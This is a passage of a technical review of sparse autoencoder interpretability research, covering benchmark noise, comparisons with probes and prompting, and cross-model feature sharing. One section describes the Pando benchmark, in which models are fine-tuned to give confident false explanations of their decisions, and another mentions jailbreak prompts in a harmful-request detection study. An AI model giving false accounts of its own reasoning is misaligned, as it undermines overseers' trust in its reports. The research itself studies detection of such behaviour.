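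The case against SCR is weaker for earlier results, because Karvonen and colleagues report it mainly with 20 latents removed, where its correlation with quality is still positive. Chanin points out that the correlation with 10 latents removed ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the synthetic data, but each variant had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation from five items can easily be off by 0.5. The stronger reasons to drop SCR are the perfect dictionary's low score and the reversal between 10 and 100 latents. The reversal matters because nobody knows in advance how many latents is too many for a given model.

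### Telling similar SAEs apart

Most papers on SAEs compare a new design with a close relative. To imitate this, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differ only in how many nested dictionary sizes they sample at each training step. Each variant had three training seeds and nine usable checkpoints per seed, so every metric produced 108 scores. For each metric, Chanin then calculated

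Share due to variant = variance between variants ÷ (variance between variants + variance between seeds + variance between checkpoints)

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials, so a share above 0.20 is good evidence that a metric can distinguish the variants. Only 7 of 34 metrics passed, counting each setting of a test as a separate metric. Four of the seven are basic measurements: mean squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, and the fraction of latents that are not dead. The other three are the 113-dataset probing test with one latent, the same test with five, and RAVEL's overall score.

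For SCR with 10 latents removed, the variant accounted for 9% of the variance, the training seed for 45% and the checkpoint for 46%. For the original probing test with one latent, the seed accounted for 71%. On nine metrics, including these two, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. If winners were picked at random, this would happen on about 13 of the 34 metrics, so the count adds no evidence that these nine are worse than the others. It does show that when a paper trains each variant only once, the winner can depend on the seed.

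The four variants might also be almost equally good, in which case a good metric should not separate them. The reconstruction measures ranked them in the same order for every seed, so the SAEs do differ in some way, but better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean better features. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the task tests missed a real difference in quality. Either way, the task tests could not have supported a claim that one variant was better.

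Large differences between SAEs are easier to detect. Among the four BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs from the training check, Chanin divided the spread between SAEs by the fluctuation between checkpoints of one SAE. This ratio was 14.2 for mean squared error, 5.4 to 6.6 for the 113-dataset probing test, 2.6 for RAVEL's overall score and 1.8 for automated interpretability. The rankings from different metrics also agreed fairly well on these SAEs, with an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 on the close variants. On the close variants, the original probing test's rankings with one latent and with ten were negatively correlated (−0.4).

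### Why the larger probing suite does best

Chanin attributes the 113-dataset test's reliability to averaging over many more datasets and using cross-validation to choose each probe's regularisation strength (the penalty on large weights), so that less depends on one fixed training setting. The datasets come from a project on whether SAEs make better probes. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the project aimed to cover a wide range of challenging tasks to avoid looking only where success would be easy to find.

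The number of tasks alone can't explain the drop in noise. Averaging over 113 independent tasks instead of the original 35 should reduce noise by a factor of √(113/35), or about 1.8. On the main audited SAE, one-latent noise fell by more than that, from 0.009 to 0.001, so the better probe training probably matters too. On the Llama SAE, however, the standard deviation was 0.003 for both versions of the suite.

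An SAE can also score well on probing when its decoder directions are useless for changing the model's behaviour. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a working SAE, so that each latent kept its activations but received another latent's direction. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. Both probing tests and automated interpretability stayed the same within noise, because they don't use the decoder.

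Sparse probing stops distinguishing between SAEs when scores are near the maximum. When probes used 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE in the synthetic check detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An improvement from 0.7 to 0.79 would hardly show up in the score. Using fewer latents or harder concepts leaves more room for scores to differ.

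### How far the audit reaches

The training check uses only Gemma-2-2B, and the synthetic check of true quality uses only SynthSAEBench, apart from the small variants described above. Only the reruns cover other language models, and they lack RAVEL results for those models because SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only with Gemma-2-2B.

The number of seeds is small throughout. The long BatchTopK and Matryoshka runs had one training seed each, and the close variants had three, which is barely enough to estimate the shares of variance. The close variants also trained for only 300 million tokens and may not have converged.

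RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so Chanin could not test either on synthetic data. Their scores are repeatable and improve with training, but nobody has shown that they track the quality of the underlying features. The softly frozen SAE nearly tied with a fully trained one on automated interpretability, which is a reason for caution.

### What remains of Matryoshka's lead

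Karvonen and colleagues found Matryoshka SAEs best on five tests: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. The audit rejects SCR and TPP, so only the first three remain. Matryoshka's SCR gains in larger dictionaries also come from a rejected test.

The difference in absorption is still large enough to rank Matryoshka above BatchTopK. In the Matryoshka paper, Bussmann and colleagues report rates of 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK at an L0 of 40. Nobody has published this test's rerun noise, but the gap of 0.44 would be unreliable only if the standard deviation exceeded 0.44 ÷ 3.93 = 0.11, and no test in the audit had one above 0.06. Matryoshka also needed only one latent per first letter, compared with three for BatchTopK.

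Two other results in the paper don't depend on SCR or TPP. The directions of Matryoshka latents overlap less, measured by each latent's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour. Bussmann and colleagues also trained small SAEs on the dictionaries themselves to see how far their directions could be built from shared parts. These small SAEs explained 42% of the variance in Matryoshka's directions and 55% in BatchTopK's. Both results fit the claim that Matryoshka merges fewer concepts, but they don't show that it finds the right features.

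In the same paper, Matryoshka beat BatchTopK on the original sparse probing suite at all five sparsity levels. If the two methods were equal, this would happen by chance about once in 32 times. But *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* compares them on the 113-dataset suite, with five training seeds each, and finds almost no difference. The table shows accuracy with one latent and the overall RAVEL score.

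| Latents | Probing, BatchTopK | Probing, Matryoshka | RAVEL, BatchTopK | RAVEL, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.767 | 0.768 | 0.729 | 0.731 |
| 65,536 | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.745 | 0.737 |
| 131,072 | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.751 | 0.739 |
| 524,288 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.748 | 0.743 |

Only two gaps are large enough to be reliable when the five-run formula is applied to the spread between training seeds. Both are in RAVEL scores, at 65,536 and 131,072 latents, and both favour BatchTopK. This doesn't refute Matryoshka's lead on RAVEL in SAEBench, because the conditions differ. The SAEs here were trained on 50 million tokens instead of 500 million, on activations rescaled to have equal variance in every direction, and with L0 targets of 200 to 800, chosen separately for each method. Karvonen and colleagues had already found that Matryoshka's advantages often disappear above an L0 of 200,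 so its lead on RAVEL holds, at most, for sparser codes.

The Matryoshka paper does not claim a lead on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs scored about the same as BatchTopK SAEs on automated interpretability and slightly lower on explained variance (70% against 72% at an L0 of 40). Bussmann and colleagues also tested SAEs on a model trained only on chess games, where the state of the board provides known features to look for. Matryoshka SAEs did no better than four other kinds at low L0 and somewhat worse at high L0. The researchers give this little weight because the model is small (512 dimensions), so a high L0 uses up much of its capacity.

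The audit also weakens the evidence for some of the design decisions. Bussmann and colleagues compared fixed sizes for the nested dictionaries with sizes drawn at random during training. The random version did slightly worse on SCR and the original probing test, which is partly why they used fixed sizes in their main experiments. Neither test can reliably detect a difference that small. The later Gemma Scope 2 SAEs appear to use random sizes.

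## Do extracted features do better than simpler methods on practical tasks?

Practical tasks let researchers compare SAEs with simpler methods such as prompting, because every method is scored on the same scale by its result, for example whether it caught a harmful request or made a model write about baseball. The scores in the last few sections are mostly for comparing one SAE with another, and they don't work for a prompt, which has no latents and reconstructs nothing.

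A score on a practical task means little unless it is compared with that of a strong simple method. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that classifiers built on SAE latents slightly beat ordinary ones at spotting misuse of biology. Their SAE classifier used each latent's highest value across the whole prompt. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on several dozen datasets. When both classifiers read only the last token, the SAE classifier won 2.2% of the time. When it read the whole prompt and the ordinary classifier still read only the last token, it won 19.6% of the time. Its win rate fell to 8.7% when the ordinary classifier could learn which tokens to read. More than half of the SAE classifier's wins had therefore come from reading more of the prompt, which an ordinary classifier can also do.

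### Probing under difficult conditions

The main experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 113 yes-or-no datasets, which later became SAEBench's larger probing suite. The SAE probes were k-sparse, with 16 or 128 latents. With plenty of clean data, an ordinary probe should find a good direction by itself. The hope was that SAEs would help when data is scarce or misleading, since a probe limited to a few meaningful latents is less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training set.

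The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. With many SAEs to choose from, one will beat the baseline on some dataset by luck, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared two hypothetical researchers instead of counting wins. The first has five ordinary methods, picks the one with the best AUC on validation data, and uses it on the test data. The second does the same but can also pick an SAE probe. SAEs are useful if the second researcher gets better test results. If the SAE probe looks best in validation, at 0.91 against 0.90, but scores 0.88 on the test data where the ordinary probe would have scored 0.90, then having the SAE option lowered the second researcher's test AUC by 0.02.

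With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the second researcher picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average. The harder conditions did not change the picture:

- With 2 to 1,024 training examples, adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any size.
- The same was true when positive examples made up anything from 5% to 95% of the data.
- For label noise, up to half of the training labels were wrong. Validation data would have been wrong too, so the test compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe had no advantage.
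- For shifted data, eight datasets had test examples of a different kind from the training examples, such as text in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression did better overall.

In one of the shifted datasets, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent that a language model described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French text. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The description fit the text it was based on but was too broad, because it left out the latent's dependence on language.

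They also asked a language model to rank the latents in three of these probes by relevance, so they could drop the irrelevant ones. Dropping them raised AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the datasets, much less than the shift had lowered it. Across eight kinds of SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, probes on the newer kinds did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

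SAEs did better with a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels really were ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the result contradicted 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, probably because a classifier with one input has little capacity to learn the errors. But the sentences where logistic regression disagreed with the labels also revealed the mislabelling, so an SAE wasn't needed to find it.

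### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a task closer to real use, detecting harmful user requests. They worked with layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts included jailbreaks (text meant to get past a model's refusals) and harmless wrappers, such as a question about how many words a harmful text contains. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and wrappers, so a probe that had learned only what the training prompts looked like should fail.

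An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, the SAE probe fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The limit on latents explains only part of this. Smith and colleagues also trained an unrestricted probe on the SAE's reconstruction. Its AUC was lower than that of a probe on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Since the unrestricted probe could use everything in the reconstruction, the SAE must have discarded information that mattered on unfamiliar prompts.

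The linear probe scored 0.999, so an SAE could at best tie with it. Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons why it did not. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some, or misleading patterns may have had latents as clean as those for the real signal. They could not determine which of these explanations were correct. This experiment and other negative results led them to cut back on SAE research.

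The final scores leave out a contribution the SAEs made earlier in the project. A latent for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected the data before the comparison, which also kept the linear probe from learning the wrong cue. They may not have needed an SAE to find the flaw, though. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in another dataset through an SAE latent, then reached the same conclusion by running a linear probe over ordinary text and reading the tokens it scored highest.

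### AxBench

Features can be used to detect a concept or to steer a model (push it to express the concept). *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses for 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the automated descriptions of SAE latents on Neuronpedia, a public website. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that express it, and the subject model supplied texts that do not. The detection test also included hard negatives, which are texts that use a related word in a different sense.

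The strongest simple method was the difference in means:

w = mean activation on texts with the concept − mean activation on texts without it

To detect the concept, one takes a reading of the activation along w. To steer, one adds a multiple of w to the activations while the model answers an ordinary instruction. A language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept (C), on following the instruction (I) and on fluency (F), and the steering score is the harmonic mean:

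Steering score = 3 ÷ (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. The steering strength was chosen using half of the instructions, and the score was measured on the other half. The scores in the table are averages over the four sites.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
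| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts, without the subject model | 0.914 | not applicable |

The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries. Choosing the latent with labelled data instead of its description raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the shortfall came from descriptions that did not fit their latents. Wu and colleagues also attribute part of the SAEs' poor results to the descriptions. But the better-chosen latents only matched a classifier that counts words and does not use the model's internals.

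Latents that detected concepts better did not steer better, and the linear probe, which was almost the best detector of all, steered worse than the SAE. Difference in means steered better than the SAE on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half, which is a consistent but not large lead. Prompting steered far better than both the SAE and difference in means.

### Choosing better latents for steering

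Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because the latents' descriptions were bad. They replaced the descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag, filtered out latents with little direct effect on the output, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting was still better.

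This shows that a dictionary contains latents that steer well and that some of them can be found with labelled data. It is weaker evidence for how SAEs compare with LoRA. The LoRA figure comes from AxBench's concepts, and prompting also improved when Jørgensen and Hansen switched to the simpler tags, so LoRA might have improved too. Keeping the 50 best pairs also selects concepts that the SAE handles well, whereas a user who needs a model to talk about one particular thing can't choose a different concept. A fair test would fix the list of concepts before anyone looks at the dictionary, give every method the same labels, and rerun them all.

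*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) selected latents by their effect on the model's next-token predictions. The researchers averaged −log p over the k most likely next tokens, amplified one latent, and measured how much the average changed. They took the latents that changed it most, in either direction, as candidates. Average steering scores on their three models rose from 0.13–0.17 without selection to 0.29–0.40 with it. An earlier selection method reached 0.23–0.29. By these averages, the new method is about 30% better than the earlier one, although the abstract reports 52.52%. Wang and colleagues also tried several groups of candidates and kept the best for each SAE, which may inflate the result.

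### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

That paper mainly tested whether interpretability predicts usefulness. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, using five kinds and six sparsity levels on each of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each SAE SAEBench's automated interpretability score and an AxBench-style steering score for 100 of its latents. Kendall's τ between the two scores, which compares rankings pair by pair, was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). This means that in a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one is better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

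The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (τ = 0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and absent among the densest. Measurement error may also make the link look weaker than it is, since both scores depend on a language model's judgments of a sample of latents.

The abstract adds that the link vanishes once one selects the best latents for steering. But the τ of −0.07 behind this claim is a correlation between interpretability and the percentage by which selection improved each SAE's score. Suppose selection raises one SAE from 0.10 to 0.30 and another from 0.20 to 0.40. The second is better both before and after, but the first has twice the percentage gain. So the result shows that interpretability does not predict how much an SAE benefits from selection. Testing whether it predicts steering with the selected latents would require a correlation with the scores after selection.

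*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) explains why a latent can score well and still steer badly. It points out that researchers usually find latents by observation, for instance by checking which ones are active when a behaviour occurs, but then use them to intervene. Observation isn't enough to predict what an intervention will do. Suppose activations have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is 0 on every natural prompt. A model that outputs x₁ and one that outputs x₁ + 5x₂ then behave identically on all the data, so every score computed from that data is the same for both. But adding 1 to x₂ leaves the first model's output unchanged and raises the second's by 5.

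Someone with access to the model can estimate the effect from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activation:

Predicted effect = mean of (change to the activation · gradient of the output)

Guo and colleagues switched off single latents in four pairs of models and SAEs. When the output changed, the gradient had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. The probe did worse than chance, perhaps because it uses only the last token and predicts no change for a latent that is inactive there.

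In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the latent that an observational method ranked first had little effect, but switching off the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. This example was chosen after the results were known, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

Observation can still find latents that steer. Jørgensen and Hansen found that their selection worked nearly as well without the filter for effects on the output. But a good detection score is no evidence for a claim about steering, as AxBench's linear probes show.

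### When a model won't explain itself

The strongest argument for looking inside a model is that its own explanation of its behaviour may be missing or false. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues built a benchmark around this problem in *Pando* (2026). They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to use ten labelled fields to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy learned its own hidden rule, a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A third of the copies learned to explain the true rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a confident explanation that cites only irrelevant fields.

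An agent sees ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool. GPT-5.1 uses these to work out a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the percentage of the model's decisions on those inputs that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly.

| What the agent sees besides ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
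| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (a refined gradient method) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE latents with descriptions | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing with transcoders | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the explanation was true, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. Otherwise, gradient methods added about three to five percentage points, while SAEs and transcoders did not reliably help. Relevance patching's lead grew to about ten points when only three decisions were available instead of ten.

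The agent might have failed to use good information from the SAE, so Zhong and colleagues also checked that information directly. Gradient scores separated the fields in the rule from the other fields with an AUC above 0.79, while scores from SAE latents were at chance, about 0.50. An automated research agent then ran 78 experiments to improve the method, trying SAE latents among other signals, and found only modest gains beyond relevance patching.

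The design puts SAEs at a disadvantage because their dictionaries come from Gemma Scope, which predates the fine-tuning, so they may have no latents for the new rules. Training SAEs on some of the fine-tuned models would show how much this matters. But an auditor using an off-the-shelf dictionary would have the same problem, which gradient methods avoid because they need no dictionary.

### A search tool instead of a dictionary

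Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, ask whether an SAE provides anything that searching its training data would not. They gave a language-model agent a database of 26 million activations from Gemma-2-9B, each stored with the surrounding text. To interpret an activation, the agent looks up similar ones, reads their texts, guesses the theme, computes a direction for it, subtracts that direction from the activation and searches again with the remainder. They compared the agent with Gemma Scope SAEs and with an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations.

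On ten AxBench concepts, the agent had a detection AUC of 0.892, the oracle 0.877 and the SAE 0.704. On hard negatives alone, the scores were 0.856, 0.756 and 0.693. But for this task the agent wrote 25 pairs of sentences and took the difference in means, so the result largely repeats AxBench, where difference in means scored 0.921 at the same layer. The SAE latent was again chosen by its description, whereas AxBench's SAE latents reached 0.907 at that layer when chosen with labelled data.

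For steering, the agent scored 0.20 and the SAE 0.02. The true difference is probably less than tenfold, because SAEs scored 0.14 at this layer in AxBench, which used more concepts and a different judge.

The other experiments are more informative because they don't start from a named concept. Each method received the average activation over a passage and had to list five main concepts. The agent covered more of the passage's content than the SAE or the oracle did, both on Wikipedia paragraphs and on summaries of US bills. For the bills, Balasubramanian and Feizi first had to add legal documents to the database. They present being able to do this as an advantage of search, since adding a subject to an SAE means retraining it, but it also means they adjusted only one method to the test.

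In another experiment, each of 20 fine-tuned models gave hints about a secret word without revealing it. The oracle found the word or a closely related one 80% of the time, the agent 73% and the SAE 51%. The agent needed only one search per guess.

### The case for SAEs

Most of these tests begin with a concept that people have already labelled, which is where supervised methods are strongest. An SAE needs no labels, so it might reveal something nobody thought to look for, as the question-mark latent did. Smith and colleagues also consider discovery the most promising use. To test it, one could hide an unexpected property in several models or datasets and give teams with and without SAEs the same time and money, counting false leads as well as correct findings. The teams without SAEs would need good alternatives. Sam Marks, a co-author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, notes that searching the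 training data by meaning was a good baseline in an exercise where teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The SAE came last in the secret-word experiment, which is a small test of this kind.

Marks also objects to drawing conclusions about SAEs from sparse probing. He argues that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not give probes that cope better with unfamiliar data. The idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts is a separate hypothesis and could be false. Synthetic data with planted features could settle this. If a sparse probe on the planted features does no better than an ordinary probe after a distribution shift, then losing such a comparison is weak evidence about the quality of an SAE's dictionary. Smith and colleagues now also doubt that an ideal SAE would have won their test. The objection does not apply to their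 result for probes on the SAE's reconstruction, because that result shows lost information and does not depend on sparsity.

Another participant in that discussion suggested that the SAE may have found the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the one in the labels. If so, the test should be how well latents predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse. SAEs did not help in Pando, which uses a test of this type, but the harmful-intent experiment has not yet been run this way.

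It is debatable whether a linear probe's win counts as a win for interpretability. The probe reads the model's activations, so its success shows that they contain the concept in a simple form. Marks would count the win only if people learn something from the direction the probe finds. Reading the texts that a probe scores highest, as Kantamneni and colleagues did to confirm a flaw in a dataset, arguably meets that standard. Using the probe only as a classifier does not, and a win of that kind suggests that the task never needed interpretability. Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only the text would help test this, and in AxBench simple word counts came within 0.03 of the best detector.

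Marks most values using features to correct a model when no data separates the good reason for its behaviour from the bad one. In the *Sparse Feature Circuits* experiment with biographies of professors and nurses, people removed the gender latents without any examples that separated gender from profession. Few other methods can work under that restriction. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also does well, so the task was easier than it seemed. Someone replying to him doubted that the restriction is realistic, because the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting the missing examples. A harder version of the task would use a misleading cue that no list of words captures, and give a competing team as many hours as the interpretability team to write or collect data that separates that cue from the real one.

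## Do features found in one model carry over to another?

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each model, so they have to describe a new set of latents each time. If features carried over, people could describe a latent once and then compare how several models use it. Whether features carry over is hard to test, because some methods make two models' latents agree by construction.

### Matching separate dictionaries

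Latent 500 in one SAE has no relation to latent 500 in another, because the numbering depends on the random start of training. Comparing directions doesn't reliably match features either, because two models may have activations of different widths, and even models of equal width arrange their features differently. For example, one model might store "French" at (1, 0) and "legal text" at (0, 1), while another stores them rotated by 90°, at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Comparing directions would then match "legal text" in the first model with "French" in the second.

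Both models can read the same text, though, so researchers can pair latents that are active in the same places. Two papers from October 2024 used this approach to test the universality hypothesis that different models learn the same features. *Towards Universality* compared a Transformer, the usual design for language models, with Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text. To its authors' knowledge, it was the first to measure the similarity of the two designs' features with SAEs. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* compared language models in a similar way. According to Ognev and colleagues, this kind of matching needs models with the same tokenizer and pairs only a minority of latents.

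Ognev and colleagues used matching as a baseline for SharedSAE, their dictionary for four language models. For each latent in one model's SAE, they found the latent in another model's SAE with the most correlated activity. The median correlation was 0.43 to 0.45, depending on the text sample. The same procedure gave 0.77 for two SAEs trained on one model, Qwen3-1.7B, from different seeds. Some of the mismatch between models therefore comes from the SAEs, so a poor match doesn't prove that the models have different features.

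### Training one dictionary for several models

The alternative is to train one set of latents for all the models at once. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but training pushes latent 500 to stand for the same thing in all of them. This involves four steps:

1. Align the text. One tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token where another has "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extend whichever piece of text is shorter until the two match, then keep each model's activation at the last token of the match. Ognev and colleagues extended this to four models. About 93% of their matches were a single token in every model, and only 9 of some 11,500 passages failed, all because of non-Latin scripts or very long numbers.
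2. Equalise the scale. Suppose two models' codes are (800, 600) and (0, 1), and only one latent may be active. Their sum is (800, 601), which selects the first latent, so the second model has no influence. Dividing each code by its length first gives (0.8, 0.6) + (0, 1) = (0.8, 1.6), which selects the second latent. Without this step, Gemma had 93% of the influence in an early version of SharedSAE.
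3. Choose the active latents. In a joint choice, all the models' codes are added up and the k largest entries become active in every model. In a solo choice, one model's code decides alone.
4. Reconstruct one model from another. Training passes model A's code through model B's decoder and penalises the error in B's activation. When Ognev and colleagues left this penalty out of an early version, each model's reconstruction from its own code hardly changed, but explained variance across models fell from 0.60 to 0.04. Good reconstruction of every model is therefore no evidence that the latents mean the same thing in each.

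Existing methods differ mainly in the last two steps:

- Universal SAEs (USAEs), which Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, developed for vision models, pick one model at random at each training step. That model's code has to reconstruct all the models.
- SPARC, by Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, always uses a joint choice. Each model keeps its own values for the chosen latents, and training includes reconstruction across models.
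- Crosscoders use a single code for all the models, so a latent has the same value in each.
- SharedSAE resembles SPARC but gives the models equal influence, and in half of the training steps one random model makes a solo choice.

Ognev and colleagues trained all four methods on the same models, giving each method 32,768 latents with 128 active. The table gives the average explained variance and the median correlation of a latent's activity between models.

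| Method | Explained variance, joint | Explained variance, solo | Correlation, joint | Correlation, solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 0.831 | – | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| SPARC | 0.732 | 0.613 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| USAE | – | 0.760 | – | 0.00 |

With solo choices, SharedSAE explains 96.6% as much variance as the separate SAEs, and its correlation is 1.8 times theirs. The crosscoder explained only 57% of the variance. The correlations for SPARC and USAE may understate both methods, because they come from versions trained for 8 and 32 passes through the data, while the explained variance figures come from versions trained for 64.

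### How a joint choice inflates agreement

SPARC has the highest correlation under a joint choice and a median of zero under solo choices. A joint choice makes a latent active on the same tokens in every model, and that alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose a latent is active on a share p of tokens, and its strengths in the two models are unrelated but have the same mean μ and variance σ². Over all tokens, including those where both values are zero,

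Correlation = (1 − p)μ² ÷ ((1 − p)μ² + σ²)

If the latent is active on 1% of tokens, with strengths spread evenly between 1 and 3, the correlation is 3.96 ÷ (3.96 + 0.33) = 0.92. The models match only in which tokens the latent is active on, and the joint choice imposed that match.

The same problem affects the main evidence for SPARC. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained it on a DINO image model and on the image and text halves of CLIP. For each latent and model, they counted the labels of the 50 test images with the highest activations, then compared the counts a and b from two models:

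Overlap = Σ min(a, b) ÷ Σ max(a, b), summed over labels

If one model's images include 40 cats and 10 dogs and the other's 30 cats and 20 dogs, the overlap is (30 + 10) ÷ (40 + 20) = 0.67. SPARC averaged 0.80, compared with 0.22 for USAE. SPARC still reached 0.73 without reconstruction across models, but only 0.26 when latents were chosen separately for each model. The joint choice also applied during the test, so each latent's top images came from the same set in every model. A latent chosen for exactly 50 images would have nearly the same top images in every model, whatever it responded to. The gap between 0.80 and 0.22 therefore partly reflects the selection rule.

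SPARC's zero in the solo test, by contrast, understates how well its latents match across models. When latents were selected for each model separately, Gemma used only 7,719, while OLMo used 31,097. Pairs of models that include Gemma had median correlations of 0.74 to 0.77, measured on about 7,500 common latents. The other pairs had medians of zero, measured on 25,000 or more latents, most of them rare. To compare the methods on equal terms, Ognev and colleagues took each method's 13,065 most-used latents and counted how many of a latent's 50 strongest positions in one model were also among the 50 strongest in another. SharedSAE still led, but by less than the correlations suggest, with a median of 33, compared with 28 for USAE, 19 for SPARC and 13 for matched SAEs.

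Crosscoders are harder to test this way because their single code doesn't show which model made a latent active. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain why reading one model at a time, with the other models' inputs left empty, can fail. They trained crosscoders on a teacher model and on a student before and after it learned from the teacher. The student's two versions had almost the same activations, so the crosscoder's training determined only the sum of their encoder weights. For example, weights of 3 and −1 work as well together as 1 and 1, but give very different readings separately.

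The solution is to put one version's activation in both student inputs, keep the teacher's input unchanged, and then repeat this with the other version. Any difference between the two runs must come from the student. By this measure, activation frequency changed by less than 20% for over 98% of the frequently used latents. The teacher's input still affects which latents are active, so the method tracks changes in the student but does not measure the student in isolation.

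### Reconstruction, meaning and causal effect

Latents that are active in the same places may still differ in what they contribute to each model. In SharedSAE, reconstruction carries over well. One model's code explained an average of 75% of another's variance, but this overstates the method's performance because the choice of latents depended partly on the target model and the scale came from the target's own code. In a stricter test that used only one model to choose the latents and fixed the scale in advance, that model's code recovered 92–96% of the target's loss, compared with 95–97% for the target's own code. The degradation is clearer in KL divergence, which roughly doubled, from 0.27–0.32 to 0.45–0.65.

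Ognev and colleagues used FADE to score descriptions of 100 latents in each model, counting a description as clear if its clarity score was at least 0.9. Descriptions were clear in about 11% of cases for SharedSAE and 4–10% for separate SAEs. About 17% of the shared descriptions were clear in at least one model, and the clarity scores of these averaged 0.85 across all the models, including those where they were clear. So clear descriptions tend to carry over, but most latents had no clear description in any model.

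In another test, a labeller wrote a separate description of each of 90 latents using each model's own examples. For 88 of the latents, all four descriptions named the same concept. The sample favours agreement because the researchers chose candidates partly for their high correlation between models.

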